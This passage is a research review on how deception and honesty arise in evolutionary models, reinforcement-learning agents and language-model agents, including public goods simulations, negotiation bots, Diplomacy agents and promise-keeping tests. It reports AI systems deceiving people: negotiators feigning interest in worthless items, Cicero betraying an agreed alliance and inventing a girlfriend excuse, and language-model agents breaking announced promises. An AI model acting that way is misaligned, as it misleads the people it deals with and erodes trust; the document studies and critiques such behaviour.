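Suppose that 20 of the 100 agents defect openly, 70 appear to contribute and 10 stay out. Trust is then 0.8. With a skill of 0.5, the load is 70 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 7, which the sampling factor reduces to about 0.28. The deceiver saves a contribution of 1, so it is better off deceiving. If 20 of the 70 are investigators, leakage adds 20 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8, and the total cost rises to about 0.61, which is still less than the contribution saved.

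That comparison depends on the payoff formula giving contributors and free-riders the same return from the pool, so that withholding a contribution saves the full 1. In an actual group of five, withholding would save only 0.4, and deception would then be worthwhile without investigators but not with 20 of them.

Oddly, the trust term also makes load disappear when nobody defects openly, because trust is then complete. Deceivers never lower trust, no matter how many of them investigators expose, although the psychological theory behind the term implies that evidence of deception should make people suspicious. At a skill of 0.5, the load is highest when half the population defects openly and everyone else looks honest. Even then it lowers a deceiver's payoff by only about 0.51, so when nobody investigates, a deceiver always earns more than an ordinary cooperator.

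### Six combinations of police

Sarkadi and colleagues ran six games with different sets of strategies, each at two imitation strengths. They call the lower strength (s = 1,000) weak or intermediate. The higher strength is infinite, so an agent always adopts the better strategy. The table gives average shares over 1,000 simulations. The contributors' share includes the agents that police, and loners make up the rest.

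| Game | Who polices | Contributors (s = 1,000) | Free-riders (s = 1,000) | Contributors (s infinite) | Free-riders (s infinite) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peer- and pool-punishers, with no deceivers present | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 2 | Peer- and pool-punishers | 0.193 | 0.618 | 0.195 | 0.618 |
| 3 | Pool-punishers and investigators | 0.187 | 0.592 | 0.187 | 0.594 |
| 4 | Peer-punishers and investigators | 0.202 | 0.601 | 0.203 | 0.599 |
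| 5 | Pool hybrids | 0.139 | 0.601 | 0.134 | 0.602 |
| 6 | Peer hybrids | 0.278 | 0.493 | 0.770 | 0.159 |

Without deceivers, peer-punishers made up 99.8% of the population at the lower level of imitation. They pay nothing when there is nobody to punish, while ordinary cooperators still pay the tax, so peer-punishers keep out cooperators as well as defectors.

A population of peer-punishers has no open defectors, however, so a deceiver that enters it has no load and saves the whole contribution at no cost. As deceivers replace the peer-punishers, open defection becomes safe too, and open defectors don't have to keep up an appearance. In game 2 they ended up slightly more common than deceivers (0.324 against 0.295), so much of the damage from deception came from open defectors.

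Using separate punishers for defection and deception did little better. In game 3, the share of deceivers fell to 0.215, but the share of open defectors rose to 0.378. The payoff formulas suggest why game 4 failed as well. It takes about 36 peer-punishers to make open defection less profitable than contributing, and about 62 investigators to do the same for deception, which together would be almost the whole population. Their shares could also drift from those levels, because the two types earn the same when there are no free-riders.

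Peer hybrids don't have this problem, since each one deters both kinds of free-riding. Among 99 of them, a lone open defector loses 2.8 in fines and a lone deceiver loses 1.6, while each saves only 1. Pool hybrids also punish both kinds, but they pay 0.7 in every game even when everyone is honest, so ordinary cooperators, who don't pay this, displace them.

Sarkadi and colleagues conclude that regulation of shared knowledge should be decentralised. Their example is Silk Road, an online drug market whose forums let users check a seller's past claims, and which rewarded members for exposing bad sellers. But the simulations don't isolate the effect of decentralisation. The pool hybrids, which represent a central institution, also lose a fixed amount of payoff, while the peer hybrids lose payoff mainly when there is somebody to question or punish. A central body that charged only for the cases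 it handled might do as well as the peer hybrids.

### Why imitation has to be so strong

Peer hybrids restored cooperation only when imitation was strongest. Sarkadi and colleagues take this to mean that agents must quickly learn to identify and punish sources of deception, but the payoff formulas suggest a narrower reason.

Ordinary cooperators, which contribute but leave the policing to others, threaten a population of hybrids. A lone cooperator among 99 hybrids pays a tax of 0.0202 per game. Questioning it costs each hybrid the same amount, but each hybrid gets back about 0.0002 as its share of the tax, so the cooperator earns 0.0002 less than the hybrids. If a second cooperator appears, the cost of questioning doubles for every hybrid, while each cooperator's tax stays the same. Cooperators then earn about 0.02 more than hybrids and spread, after which free-riders can spread too.

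So the outcome depends on whether anyone copies the first cooperator. With infinite imitation strength, nobody copies an agent that earns less, however small the difference. If agents follow the Fermi rule at the lower imitation strength (with s in place of 1/K), a hybrid that compares itself with the lone cooperator copies it about 45% of the time. Imitation is still strong at that level, since an agent would copy another that earned just 0.01 more with a probability above 99.99%.

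If this explanation is right, the recovery to 0.77 requires agents that respond to a difference of about one five-thousandth of a contribution, so it would probably not survive much noise. The explanation also fits Sarkadi and colleagues' finding that a higher tax helps peer hybrids, since only ordinary cooperators pay it. In game 2, where nobody investigates, a higher tax promotes deception instead, because deceivers avoid both the tax and the contribution.

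### What else the result depends on

Deceptive skill matters a great deal because load and leakage both shrink to zero as skill approaches 1. Sarkadi and colleagues found that deception becomes evolutionarily stable at maximum skill, even against peer hybrids. It isn't stable in the strict sense, since a population of deceivers produces nothing and a loner would still get 0.3. But according to the formulas, a lone deceiver can already outdo the hybrids around it once its skill exceeds about 0.68. A larger penalty can compensate. At a skill of 0.9, it would have to be about 2.6 instead of 0.8.

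In the simulations, larger penalties promoted cooperation in game 6. In game 5, the penalty had to exceed 800, a thousand times its normal value, before cooperative strategies began to benefit. A heavier fine for deceivers does not change the fixed cost that drives out pool hybrids.

The modellers chose the costs, and other models show how much such choices matter. Science Trends' *Understanding The Inner Workings Of "Fake News"* describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma by Kopp, Korb and Mills in which cooperation vanished when deception was free. When deception cost enough, the population behaved much as it would have without deceivers. Sarkadi and colleagues use intermediate costs, so neither extreme contradicts their results.

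Starting with open defectors also affects the averages, which combine how easily cooperation arises with how well it lasts. A population that began with peer hybrids might do better than 0.77 under the strongest imitation, since a lone agent of any other type earns less than the peer hybrids around it. The average share of peer hybrids was 0.742, with a standard deviation of 0.279 across simulations, so cooperation was much weaker in some runs than in others.

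Investigators in this model never punish an honest agent by mistake, which is a generous assumption. Sarkadi and colleagues themselves cite work on artificial agents in which a very sceptical listener can infer something false from a true message. False accusations would lower the payoff from honesty and so weaken the deterrent against deception.

Sarkadi (2024) later studied mixed societies of humans and machines with a limited ability to adapt. Limited adaptation is a natural case to study because the remedy in the original model depends on agents that adapt almost perfectly.

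### How cooperation creates an opening for deception

The model of conditional cooperators, honest defectors and tactical deceivers by McNally and Jackson shows more simply why deceivers do well among cooperators. Let x be the share of conditional cooperators, b the value of help and d the cost of hiding defection. As before, s is the chance that a cooperator helps an open defector by mistake, and q the chance that it fails to recognise a deceiver. The advantage of hiding defection over defecting openly is

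$$b\,q\,(1-s)\,x - d$$

If there are no conditional cooperators, x is 0 and hiding is a pure loss. With b = 1.5, q = 0.8, s = 0.2 and d = 0.2, hiding is worthwhile only when conditional cooperators make up more than about 21% of the population. Hiding is worth more when there are more conditional cooperators to fool and when they are better at refusing open defectors.

When q is constant, deceivers cannot last. If the cost of hiding is low enough for them to displace the cooperators, nobody is left to help them, and open defectors then displace them because they don't bear that cost. A brief invasion of deceivers is therefore enough to destroy cooperation permanently. If the cost of hiding is too high, deceivers never spread.

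Deceivers and cooperators can coexist if cooperators get better at spotting deception as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson represent this by setting q equal to the share of agents that are not deceivers. With b = 1.5, s = 0.2 and a cost of helping of 0.5, their equations give these stable mixtures:

| Cost of hiding (d) | Conditional cooperators | Deceivers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
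| 0.4 | 91% | 9% | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 32% | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 0.35 |

Conditional cooperators on their own would earn 1. If hiding costs less than 0.05, no mixture is stable. Deceivers displace all the cooperators, and open defectors then take over.

McNally and Jackson also looked for this relationship in primates. If every form of cooperation gives deceivers something to exploit, species that cooperate in more ways should deceive more often. They scored 24 species from 0 to 3, giving one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping care for others' young. They then compared the scores with recorded cases of tactical deception, controlling for how closely related the species were, how much each had been studied, and relative neocortex size.

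More cooperative species had more recorded deception. In the regression predicting the logarithm of the deception rate plus one, each additional point of cooperativeness was associated with an increase of 0.96 for free-ranging animals (p = 0.010) and 0.72 when captive animals were included (p = 0.005). Neocortex size had no significant effect in either case.

This is weak evidence for the causal claim. The records of deception are almost all anecdotes, and the scores don't reflect how often a species cooperates. Observers may also notice more deception in animals with more varied social lives, a bias that the control for research effort would not fully correct. McNally and Jackson call the analysis initial support for their hypothesis, not an authoritative test.

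### When better detection does not help

In the public goods model, raising the penalty for deception helps, at least when peer hybrids do the policing. In *Costly hide and seek pays*, the physicists Attila Szolnoki and Matjaž Perc show that raising the cost of deception can have the opposite effect when agents play only with their neighbours. They placed conditional cooperators, open defectors and hidden defectors on a square grid. The payoffs are the same as in the signalling games on a grid, where a larger r makes the dilemma stronger. Cooperators recognise open defectors with probability p and refuse to help them. They always help hidden defectors, who pay a cost γ in every encounter.

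In a well-mixed population, hidden defectors beat cooperators if γ is less than r. On the grid, clusters of cooperators can survive, and the three strategies may replace one another in travelling waves. Cooperators displace open defectors, open defectors displace hidden ones because hiding lowers a player's payoff, and hidden defectors displace cooperators.

With r = 0.3 and perfect recognition of open defectors, raising the cost of hiding, γ, from a low level increased the share of hidden defectors. A modest cost could therefore lead to more deception. Open defectors can spread only by displacing hidden ones, and they lost the most as γ rose. The share of hidden defectors started to fall only after open defectors had died out. When γ was above about 0.4, only cooperators survived.

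Better recognition had similarly mixed effects. With r = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, cooperators survived only if they had some ability to recognise open defectors. Beyond a certain point, better recognition reduced open defection but allowed hidden defectors to spread, and the share of cooperators barely changed. In a stronger dilemma (r = 0.7), cooperators took over the whole population at some intermediate values of p, but hidden defectors could invade at higher values.

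In this model p is the chance of recognising an open defector, and nobody ever recognises a hidden one, so the result is not an argument against detecting deception. Raising p is like adding peer-punishers in game 2, where the deceivers escape punishment anyway. Szolnoki and Perc show that stricter treatment of open defection can shift free-riding into hidden forms.

### Rewards for faking the condition

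In each of these models, an agent that cooperates only with partners who appear cooperative gives an advantage to anyone who can fake the appearance. An unconditional cooperator is easier to exploit, but nobody needs to deceive it. In the public goods model, contributors don't choose whom to help. The punishment is conditional instead, because peer-punishers fine those who visibly withhold and spare those who seem to contribute. In the worked example without investigators, hiding reduces a free-rider's payoff as much as fines from ten peer-punishers, so a free-rider does better to deceive when there are more than ten and to defect openly when there are fewer.

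Some kinds of evidence are easier for agents to fake than others. The tit-for-tat players in *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model* rely on a partner's account of its last move, and the conditional cooperators of Song and colleagues rely on a free signal. Agents can also lie about the reputation of others, although reputation seems safer because the evidence comes from third parties. In *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016) studied agents that help those with a good reputation. Once the population included deceptive strategies, agents no longer agreed about who was good, and cooperation collapsed. The problem extends beyond fixed strategies. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), a lone deceptive language-model agent usually out-earned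 its cooperative partners in a public goods game.

Insincere cooperation can sometimes help cooperators, however. *Costly hide and seek pays* describes one case in which hidden defectors enable cooperators to take over, and *On the Role of Hypocrisy in Escaping the Tragedy of the Commons* (2021) finds another in large spatial public goods games. Mild social pressure on defectors would normally be too weak to prevent collapse in these games, but cooperation can emerge once the model includes behaviour that the paper calls hypocritical. Pretenders seem to undermine cooperation when they displace peer-punishers, who deter defection, but may help it when they displace open defectors.

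## Training agents that can talk before they act

In the population models, agents can deceive only because the modeller included a deceptive strategy in a fixed list. A reinforcement learning agent has no such list. It starts with more or less random behaviour, acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that maps observations to actions) so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Unless the designers reward honesty directly, an agent becomes honest or deceptive only if that behaviour helps it earn reward during training.

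### How a learner comes to misreport

In a simple form of Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward for taking action a after observing s. After each attempt it updates that estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here r is the reward the agent has just received and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries others. Under the softmax rule, it chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the "temperature" τ sets how much it experiments. With two actions, this has the same form as the Fermi rule for imitation.

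In the report game, misreporting yields a payoff 1 higher than honesty, whatever the partner does. Once a learner's estimates reflect its partner's current behaviour, it misreports 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and over 99.99% of the time at 0.1. Two such learners, neither of which represents the idea of a lie, end up misreporting to each other and earning almost nothing.

Playing the game repeatedly doesn't solve this by itself. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) point out that an agent without memory cannot reward a partner for cooperating earlier. Memory makes such rewards possible, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and learners may be more likely to settle into it than into a cooperative one.

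### Cooperation as a property of whole policies

In most realistic settings, no single action amounts to cooperating. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore define cooperation by what a policy does over time. Their agents play a Markov game, in which everyone's actions affect both the current rewards and the next state of the world. If γ is the discount factor, player i's long-term payoff from a pair of policies is the expected value of

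$$r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2 r_{i,2} + \dots$$

The modeller picks a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks. Policies below one threshold count as cooperative, and those above a higher threshold count as defecting. Playing cooperative and defecting policies against each other gives estimates of the payoffs T, R, P and S. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some starting state, these estimates meet the four conditions Baumann sets for a two-player payoff table.

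In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival for a while. Firing earns nothing directly, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more when apples were scarce or when a hit rival stayed away for longer. In another game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are nearby at the capture.

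Both games can produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, aiming at a rival takes more skill than picking apples, while in Wolfpack, hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. A payoff table doesn't show this difference in difficulty, which may also matter for honesty. Misleading a partner successfully probably takes more skill than reporting an observation, so larger networks could make learners less honest even if the payoffs stay the same.

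Patience, or a higher discount factor, makes honesty easier to sustain in the repeated report game, but the agents of Leibo and colleagues defected more when they gave more weight to the future. In Gathering, this is probably because the extra apples arrive only after the rival has gone. Whether patience supports cooperation or defection depends on whether defecting leads to punishment or gains later.

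### Measuring honesty when messages have no fixed meaning

Gathering and Wolfpack have no messages. If a modeller adds a channel, honesty also becomes a property of a policy, because an agent may announce in one step what it will do over the next fifty. A common approach is to ask how well the messages predict something else, either a later action or a fact that only the sender knows. If M is the message and X is the thing to predict, the normalised mutual information is

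$$\frac{H(X) - H(X \mid M)}{H(X)}$$

where H(X) is the uncertainty (entropy) about X before the message and H(X | M) is the average uncertainty afterwards. The result is 0 if messages reveal nothing and 1 if they reveal X completely.

This measures how informative the announcements are, not how honest they are. Suppose an agent cooperates half the time and announces "cooperate" or "defect" before each action. The measure is 0.53 whether its announcements are right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time, because a listener could reverse announcements that are usually wrong. An agent that always promises to cooperate scores 0 if it does so half the time. If it always keeps its promise, the score is undefined because there is no uncertainty to remove. Researchers therefore also need the rate of broken promises, which requires messages with an agreed meaning. Agents that invent their own symbols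 start without agreed meanings, so early in training they can fail to inform but can hardly lie.

### Negotiators that feigned interest

Agents that learn from human conversations start with a language they can use to mislead. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two negotiators divide a few books, hats and balls. Each negotiator has their own values for the items, which total 10 points for the whole set, and can't see the other's values. If they fail to agree, both get 0.

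The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, in conversations with a fixed copy of the imitation model. They also added a planning step. The model generates 10 possible replies, simulates five continuations of the conversation for each, and sends the reply with the highest average score.

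Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" in which their models showed interest in a worthless item and later conceded it as if compromising. In their example, two hats were worth 5 points each to the model, and four books and a ball were worth nothing to it. The model first offered a person the ball in return for everything else. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats and let the person have the rest. The model got 10 points and the person got 6.

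The model made no false statement about its values in that exchange. An opening offer is neither true nor false, so this is deception without a lie in Sobel's sense. The deal was efficient, since the hats were worth only 4 to the person. By appearing to give up the books, the model may have got both hats when the person could otherwise have held out for one.

The training method explains how the agents could come to feign interest without anyone designing them to. The planner chooses messages that score well in simulated continuations of the dialogue, and it needs no explicit model of what the partner believes. Lewis and colleagues expected the imitating model to give deceptive messages a low probability because the people in the data were generally honest, but such messages can still score well in the simulations. They did not report how often each version feigned interest, so their results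 do not show how much of the behaviour came from pursuing reward and how much from copying human bargaining.

### Selfish agents that left the channel empty

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) gave agents a similar task but no human language. The agents could send strings of symbols with no initial meaning (cheap talk) or proposals that bound the sender if accepted. Self-interested agents maximised their own reward, and "prosocial" agents maximised the sum of both rewards. To find out what the symbols conveyed, the researchers trained a separate classifier to guess agent B's hidden values from the messages. Guesses made without the messages were right 20% of the time.

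| Agents | Share of best joint reward, no channel | Share of best joint reward, symbols only | B's values guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.77 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 81% |

Self-interested agents mostly repeated a single symbol, but they learned to divide the items fairly when they could exchange binding proposals. Among prosocial agents, B told A what it valued and A worked out the best division. In the table, training both agents on the sum of their rewards raised the result from 0.77 to 0.95 without communication, and communication added only another 0.04.

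Cao and colleagues say their result agrees with Crawford and Sobel, but they overstate the earlier finding when they take it to show that no communication is to be expected once interests diverge by a finite amount. In the standard example, some communication is possible until the bias reaches 0.25. The negotiators also share some interests, since both can gain if each item goes to the agent that values it more. So they may have failed to communicate partly because training didn't find a useful language. Cao and colleagues suspect instead that it was because the agents had no memory of earlier games and so could not punish a partner whose words and proposals didn't match. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, describes similarly negative results for ordinary cheap talk between self-interested agents in sequential social dilemmas.

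### Partial honesty in signalling games

In smaller games, researchers can compare what agents learn with the equilibria. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) trained two Q-learners on a version of the Crawford-Sobel game with six states from 0 to 1, six messages and 11 possible actions. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias. The agents nearly always settled close to a Nash equilibrium, usually in under a million rounds.

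Self-interested learners did communicate, but their messages carried less information as the bias grew. Between biases of 0.1 and 0.3, they reached the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. Above 0.3, babbling was the only equilibrium. Below 0.1, full honesty was possible because the sender wanted to exaggerate by less than the distance to the next state up, but the agents reached it only when the bias was close to zero. They came closer to the best equilibrium when they reduced their experimentation more slowly. Compared with the negotiation result, this suggests that a conflict of interest alone does not stop learners from developing a language, at least in a small game with a lot of practice.

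When low states were made more common than high ones, the receiver sometimes earned less than it would have by ignoring every message, even though the messages were informative, while the sender earned more. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for this.

Costly signals can also produce a mixture of honesty and bluffing. In *Honesty and deception in populations of selfish, adaptive individuals*, Catteeuw and Manderick (2016) had 100 Q-learners play the Sir Philip Sidney game in random pairs. In one case, a hungry sender dies without food, while a well-fed one survives with probability 0.8, as does a receiver that gives its food away. Begging cuts the sender's chance of survival by a tenth, and each player values the other's survival at a quarter of its own. If receivers fed all beggars and nobody else, a well-fed sender would get 1.1 by begging and 1.05 by staying silent,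 so honest signalling is not evolutionarily stable.

The learners still reached partial honesty. Hungry senders almost always begged, well-fed ones begged about half the time, and receivers fed about 90% of beggars. Catteeuw and Manderick suggest that such a mixture can be an equilibrium, but the payoffs do not support this at the observed rates. If hungry and well-fed senders are equally common, a third of beggars are well fed. Feeding a beggar then gives the receiver 1.025, and refusing gives it 1.06 on average. In the mixed equilibrium, well-fed senders would beg only about 16% of the time and receivers would feed about 62% of beggars.

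The extra trust probably arises because the learning rule makes receivers explore too little. Feeding a beggar always gives the receiver 1.025, whereas refusing gives 1 if the beggar is hungry and 1.18 if it isn't. After meeting several hungry beggars in a row, a receiver may estimate that refusing is worth less than 1.025. It then refuses only in rare random experiments, so it is slow to learn that refusing gives more on average.

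Catteeuw and Manderick also found that where honest signalling was stable, the learners often reached a different outcome, in which nobody begged and receivers always gave food. A lack of honest signals did not necessarily mean that the agents had failed to cooperate. Honest signalling emerged reliably only when it was the only Pareto-optimal equilibrium, meaning the only one where no other equilibrium would make one player better off without making the other worse off.

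### An algorithm that talks to people

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, took a more direct approach to keeping promises. They gave S#, an algorithm for repeated games, a fixed list of messages it could send at the start of each round, and connected those messages to its behaviour. S# kept its promises when playing with people and with copies of itself.

According to *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, S# establishes cooperation with people in a variety of repeated games when it can talk to them, but often fails to when it can't. Without talking, it cooperates much more with like-minded machines than with people. These results support the idea that reliable messages help people coordinate with a machine. They are weaker evidence on whether learning produces honesty because, as Cao and colleagues point out, the designers wrote the messages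 in advance and fixed how they would affect behaviour.

### Agreements and betrayal in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a long game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private and then submit their moves at the same time. Players need allies to make progress, but the rules do not enforce agreements.

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) gave agents a way to agree on contracts about joint plans. These agents did better than agents that couldn't negotiate, but agents that broke their contracts could take advantage of a community that kept theirs. The researchers then made the other agents inclined to sanction any agent that broke a contract, which greatly reduced the advantage of doing so and supported mostly truthful communication.

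This fits the analysis of repeated reports. Players see each other's moves after every turn, so they detect a broken contract at once, which corresponds to q = 1. Victims can also go beyond ending cooperation and attack the offender with their armies. Sanctions should work less well near the end of a game, when little time is left to punish. They also depend on agents being willing to punish, which the researchers built into these agents.

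Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, negotiated with people in ordinary English. One component planned its moves, and a language model wrote messages to match the plan. In 40 online games, it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Its developers described it as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke with.

Peter Park and colleagues disputed that description in *AI Deception* (2024). In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. Cicero then promised England it would defend the North Sea and, once England believed this, told Germany they could attack. In another case, Cicero went offline for ten minutes and then told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

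The disagreement is partly about what counts as honesty. If Cicero's language model describes the current plan correctly and the planner later changes it, Cicero breaks a promise without having lied. Matching messages to plans doesn't prevent that. Park and colleagues argue that the North Sea case was different, because Cicero had agreed on the attack before it made the promise. Its remark about a girlfriend was false, and checking messages against planned moves would not have caught it.

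### What work from 2025 and 2026 adds

Early experiments mainly tested whether selfish agents would use a channel at all. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen's *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) analyses the long-run behaviour of a Q-learner advising a receiver that always gives the best response to the sender's current policy. If their interests agree, babbling breaks down. When one state becomes slightly more likely than the others to produce a particular message, the receiver's response to that message moves towards that state. The message then becomes more rewarding in that state, so the sender uses it more there. In simulations with 21 states, the agents always obtained at least 98% of the possible benefit from information, even when they began by babbling.

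The sender and receiver did not reach full honesty with the standard settings, even though it would have been best for both. Because the sender sometimes experiments, the receiver partly discounts each message and chooses an action closer to the average. The sender then learns to exaggerate to compensate. Exaggeration can therefore appear without any conflict of interest, because the receiver correctly allows for errors.

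Calvano and colleagues proved that when the sender wanted higher actions than the receiver, no equilibrium was stable under learning once this bias exceeded a very small level. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, senders in lower states kept switching to the messages used in slightly higher states. Eventually no one sent the lowest message, so the receiver treated it as random and responded with an average action. That action attracted senders in states near the middle, who began to use the message, and the process started again. Despite the constant exaggeration, both sides earned more than in the best equilibrium, because the receiver always knew what each message currently meant.

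This limits the conclusion in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) that an informative way of communicating will not survive training unless it is an equilibrium. In the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, no single code survives, but messages still carry information. Their result depends heavily on the receiver adapting faster than the sender, and they expect less information to get through if the receiver adapts more slowly. Condorelli and Furlan's agents, which learned at the same rate and gradually stopped experimenting, settled into stable behavior instead. A real listener who missed a change in the code would presumably be misled until they noticed it.

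Other recent work returns to natural language, where researchers can check statements against facts that they gave the speaker. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) applies this check in four settings, including the negotiation game of Lewis and colleagues and a seller trying to persuade a buyer to visit a house. It then uses reinforcement learning over whole conversations to make language models less deceptive. Research has therefore shifted from whether deception emerges to whether training can remove it. Agreement rates do little to answer this, since 99.8% of the paper's 3,372 negotiation dialogues ended in a deal.

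### Signs that training has not produced honesty

Agents can send many messages that convey no useful information. For Cao and colleagues' self-interested agents, a classifier predicted the final division of items with 94% accuracy from the item list and the agents' messages. It was equally accurate with the list alone, because these agents asked for everything. For prosocial agents, adding the messages raised accuracy from 57% to 80%. A study should therefore compare predictions with and without the messages, and check that replacing messages with a fixed symbol changes what the receiver does. If it doesn't, the agents are babbling, and counting their truthful messages doesn't measure cooperation.

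Cooperation may also depend on familiar partners. The negotiators of Lewis and colleagues practised only with the imitating model, and those that had both reward training and planning did much worse with people:

| Partner | Model's average score | Partner's average score | Dialogues ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating model | 8.3 | 4.2 | 94.4% |
| People | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Testing agents only with their training partners would miss several problems. People often preferred walking away with nothing to giving in to a stubborn partner, but the simulated partner rarely walked away, and a failed negotiation scores 0. Cao and colleagues found that when one prosocial agent trained with several others, different pairs used their invented symbols in different ways, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.27. Prosocial agents are also easy to exploit. In the same experiments, when symbols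 were the only channel, self-interested agents paired with prosocial ones got at least 97% of the reward available to them.

Finally, the reward may already build in the behaviour the experiment is supposed to explain. Prosocial agents share information because each receives the other's reward, which turns the mixed-motive game into one of pure common interest. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents learn to cooperate in the same way, by maximising the sum of both rewards. They also learn a selfish policy, and switch to it for a while when a partner has gained too much by defecting. Switching can protect cooperation against exploitation, but it doesn't show that selfish learners would discover cooperation.

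Some rewards favour communication less directly. Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, describes agents whose reward is

$$r = \alpha e + \beta c$$

where e is the ordinary reward from the environment, c is a bonus for influencing other agents, and α and β are weights. An agent can earn the bonus with a true message or a misleading one, provided that it changes what others do. Chelărescu warns that letting agents shape each other's rewards gives a competitor a new way to manipulate the group. If a study uses such a term, it should also report the results with β set to 0. If a reward directly penalises deception, lower deception during training is what the designers asked for, and the more informative test is whether agents stay honest with new partners after the penalty has gone.

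## Testing whether language-model agents keep their word

Unlike agents that invent their own symbols, a language model starts with words that other agents already understand, so a researcher can ask it to announce an action and then check what it does. A mismatch is easy to detect but harder to interpret, because the agent may have lied, changed its mind, misread the rules, or never chosen the announcement.

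### From a private plan to a final action

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a version of the test that separates some of these cases. In one of their games, the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner who orders it and costs 8, while the cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner gets 5 − 2 = 3. If everyone orders the expensive one, each gets 10 − 8 = 2. Whatever the others order, a diner who switches from cheap to expensive gains 5 in enjoyment and pays only a fifth of the extra 6 on the bill, so that diner's payoff rises by 3.8 and each of the others loses 1.2.

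The test then runs as follows:

1. The researchers give each agent the rules and payoffs, and tell it to maximise its own payout.
2. Each agent writes a private plan, which covers what it intends to do, what it will announce, and how it will react to the other announcements.
3. The agents announce their actions one after another, and each sees the earlier announcements.
4. Each agent reads all the announcements and its own plan, then privately chooses a final action.
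5. The agents learn what everyone did and rate each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. They see their ratings again when they plan the next round.

Comparing the plan, the announcement and the action gives four patterns:

| Announcement matches plan | Action matches announcement | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Honest |
| No | Yes | Planned to mislead, but kept its word |
| Yes | No | Impulsive break |
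| No | No | Premeditated break |

A premeditated break involves a lie, provided that the written plan reflects what the agent intended, whereas an impulsive break does not.

### What the design decides

The most important design choice is whether researchers assign the agents' announcements or let the agents choose their own. Assigned announcements expose every model to the same temptations, which makes the results easy to compare. When agents choose, the promises are their own, but a selfish agent can avoid breaking its word by promising nothing. In the contribution game described in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), for example, Grok cooperated only 16% of the time but deceived the others in just 0.9% of cases. Qwen made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3% of them, about ten times the rate of any other model.

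A program can also falsify the announcement. In the stag hunt of *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), agents report what they will hunt, and the software reverses the reports of agents the researchers have marked as corrupted. The agents don't choose to send these false reports, so the experiment tests how listeners cope with them. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, the software flips each intended action with a probability of 0.1, so an agent that always meant what it said would still seem to break its word a tenth of the time.

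A one-round test shows what an agent does when its reputation doesn't matter, because nobody can punish a broken promise afterwards. Over several rounds, the agents can learn or retaliate, so a single average may hide a large change over time. A group of identical models can succeed or fail together because they all make the same choice, so a mixed group is needed to show whether one model gains at another's expense.

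### Announcements that the researchers assigned

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues tested one model at a time, with no other agents present. For example, they told a model that it had publicly announced a catch of 2 fish and that two other agents had announced 4 each, then asked what it would actually catch. They used 1,347 such scenarios for groups of three to five, asked each model five times about each one, and took its most common answer. The rate of broken promises averaged 56.6% across the nine models, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

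To judge these figures, consider a player that never looks at its own announcement. For each set of announcements by the others, the researchers assigned every possible announcement to the player being tested. In the three games with two actions, this player's choice would therefore differ from its announcement half the time. In the three games with six actions, it would differ five times in six. Its average rate would be

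$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{5}{6}\right) = \frac{2}{3}$$

or 66.7%. GPT-5-mini broke exactly 66.7% of its promises, at rates of about 50% and 83% in the two kinds of game, so it seems to have treated the announcement as irrelevant. The average of 56.6% is about 10 percentage points below this benchmark. Being told of an announcement therefore made the models, on average, somewhat more likely to carry it out.

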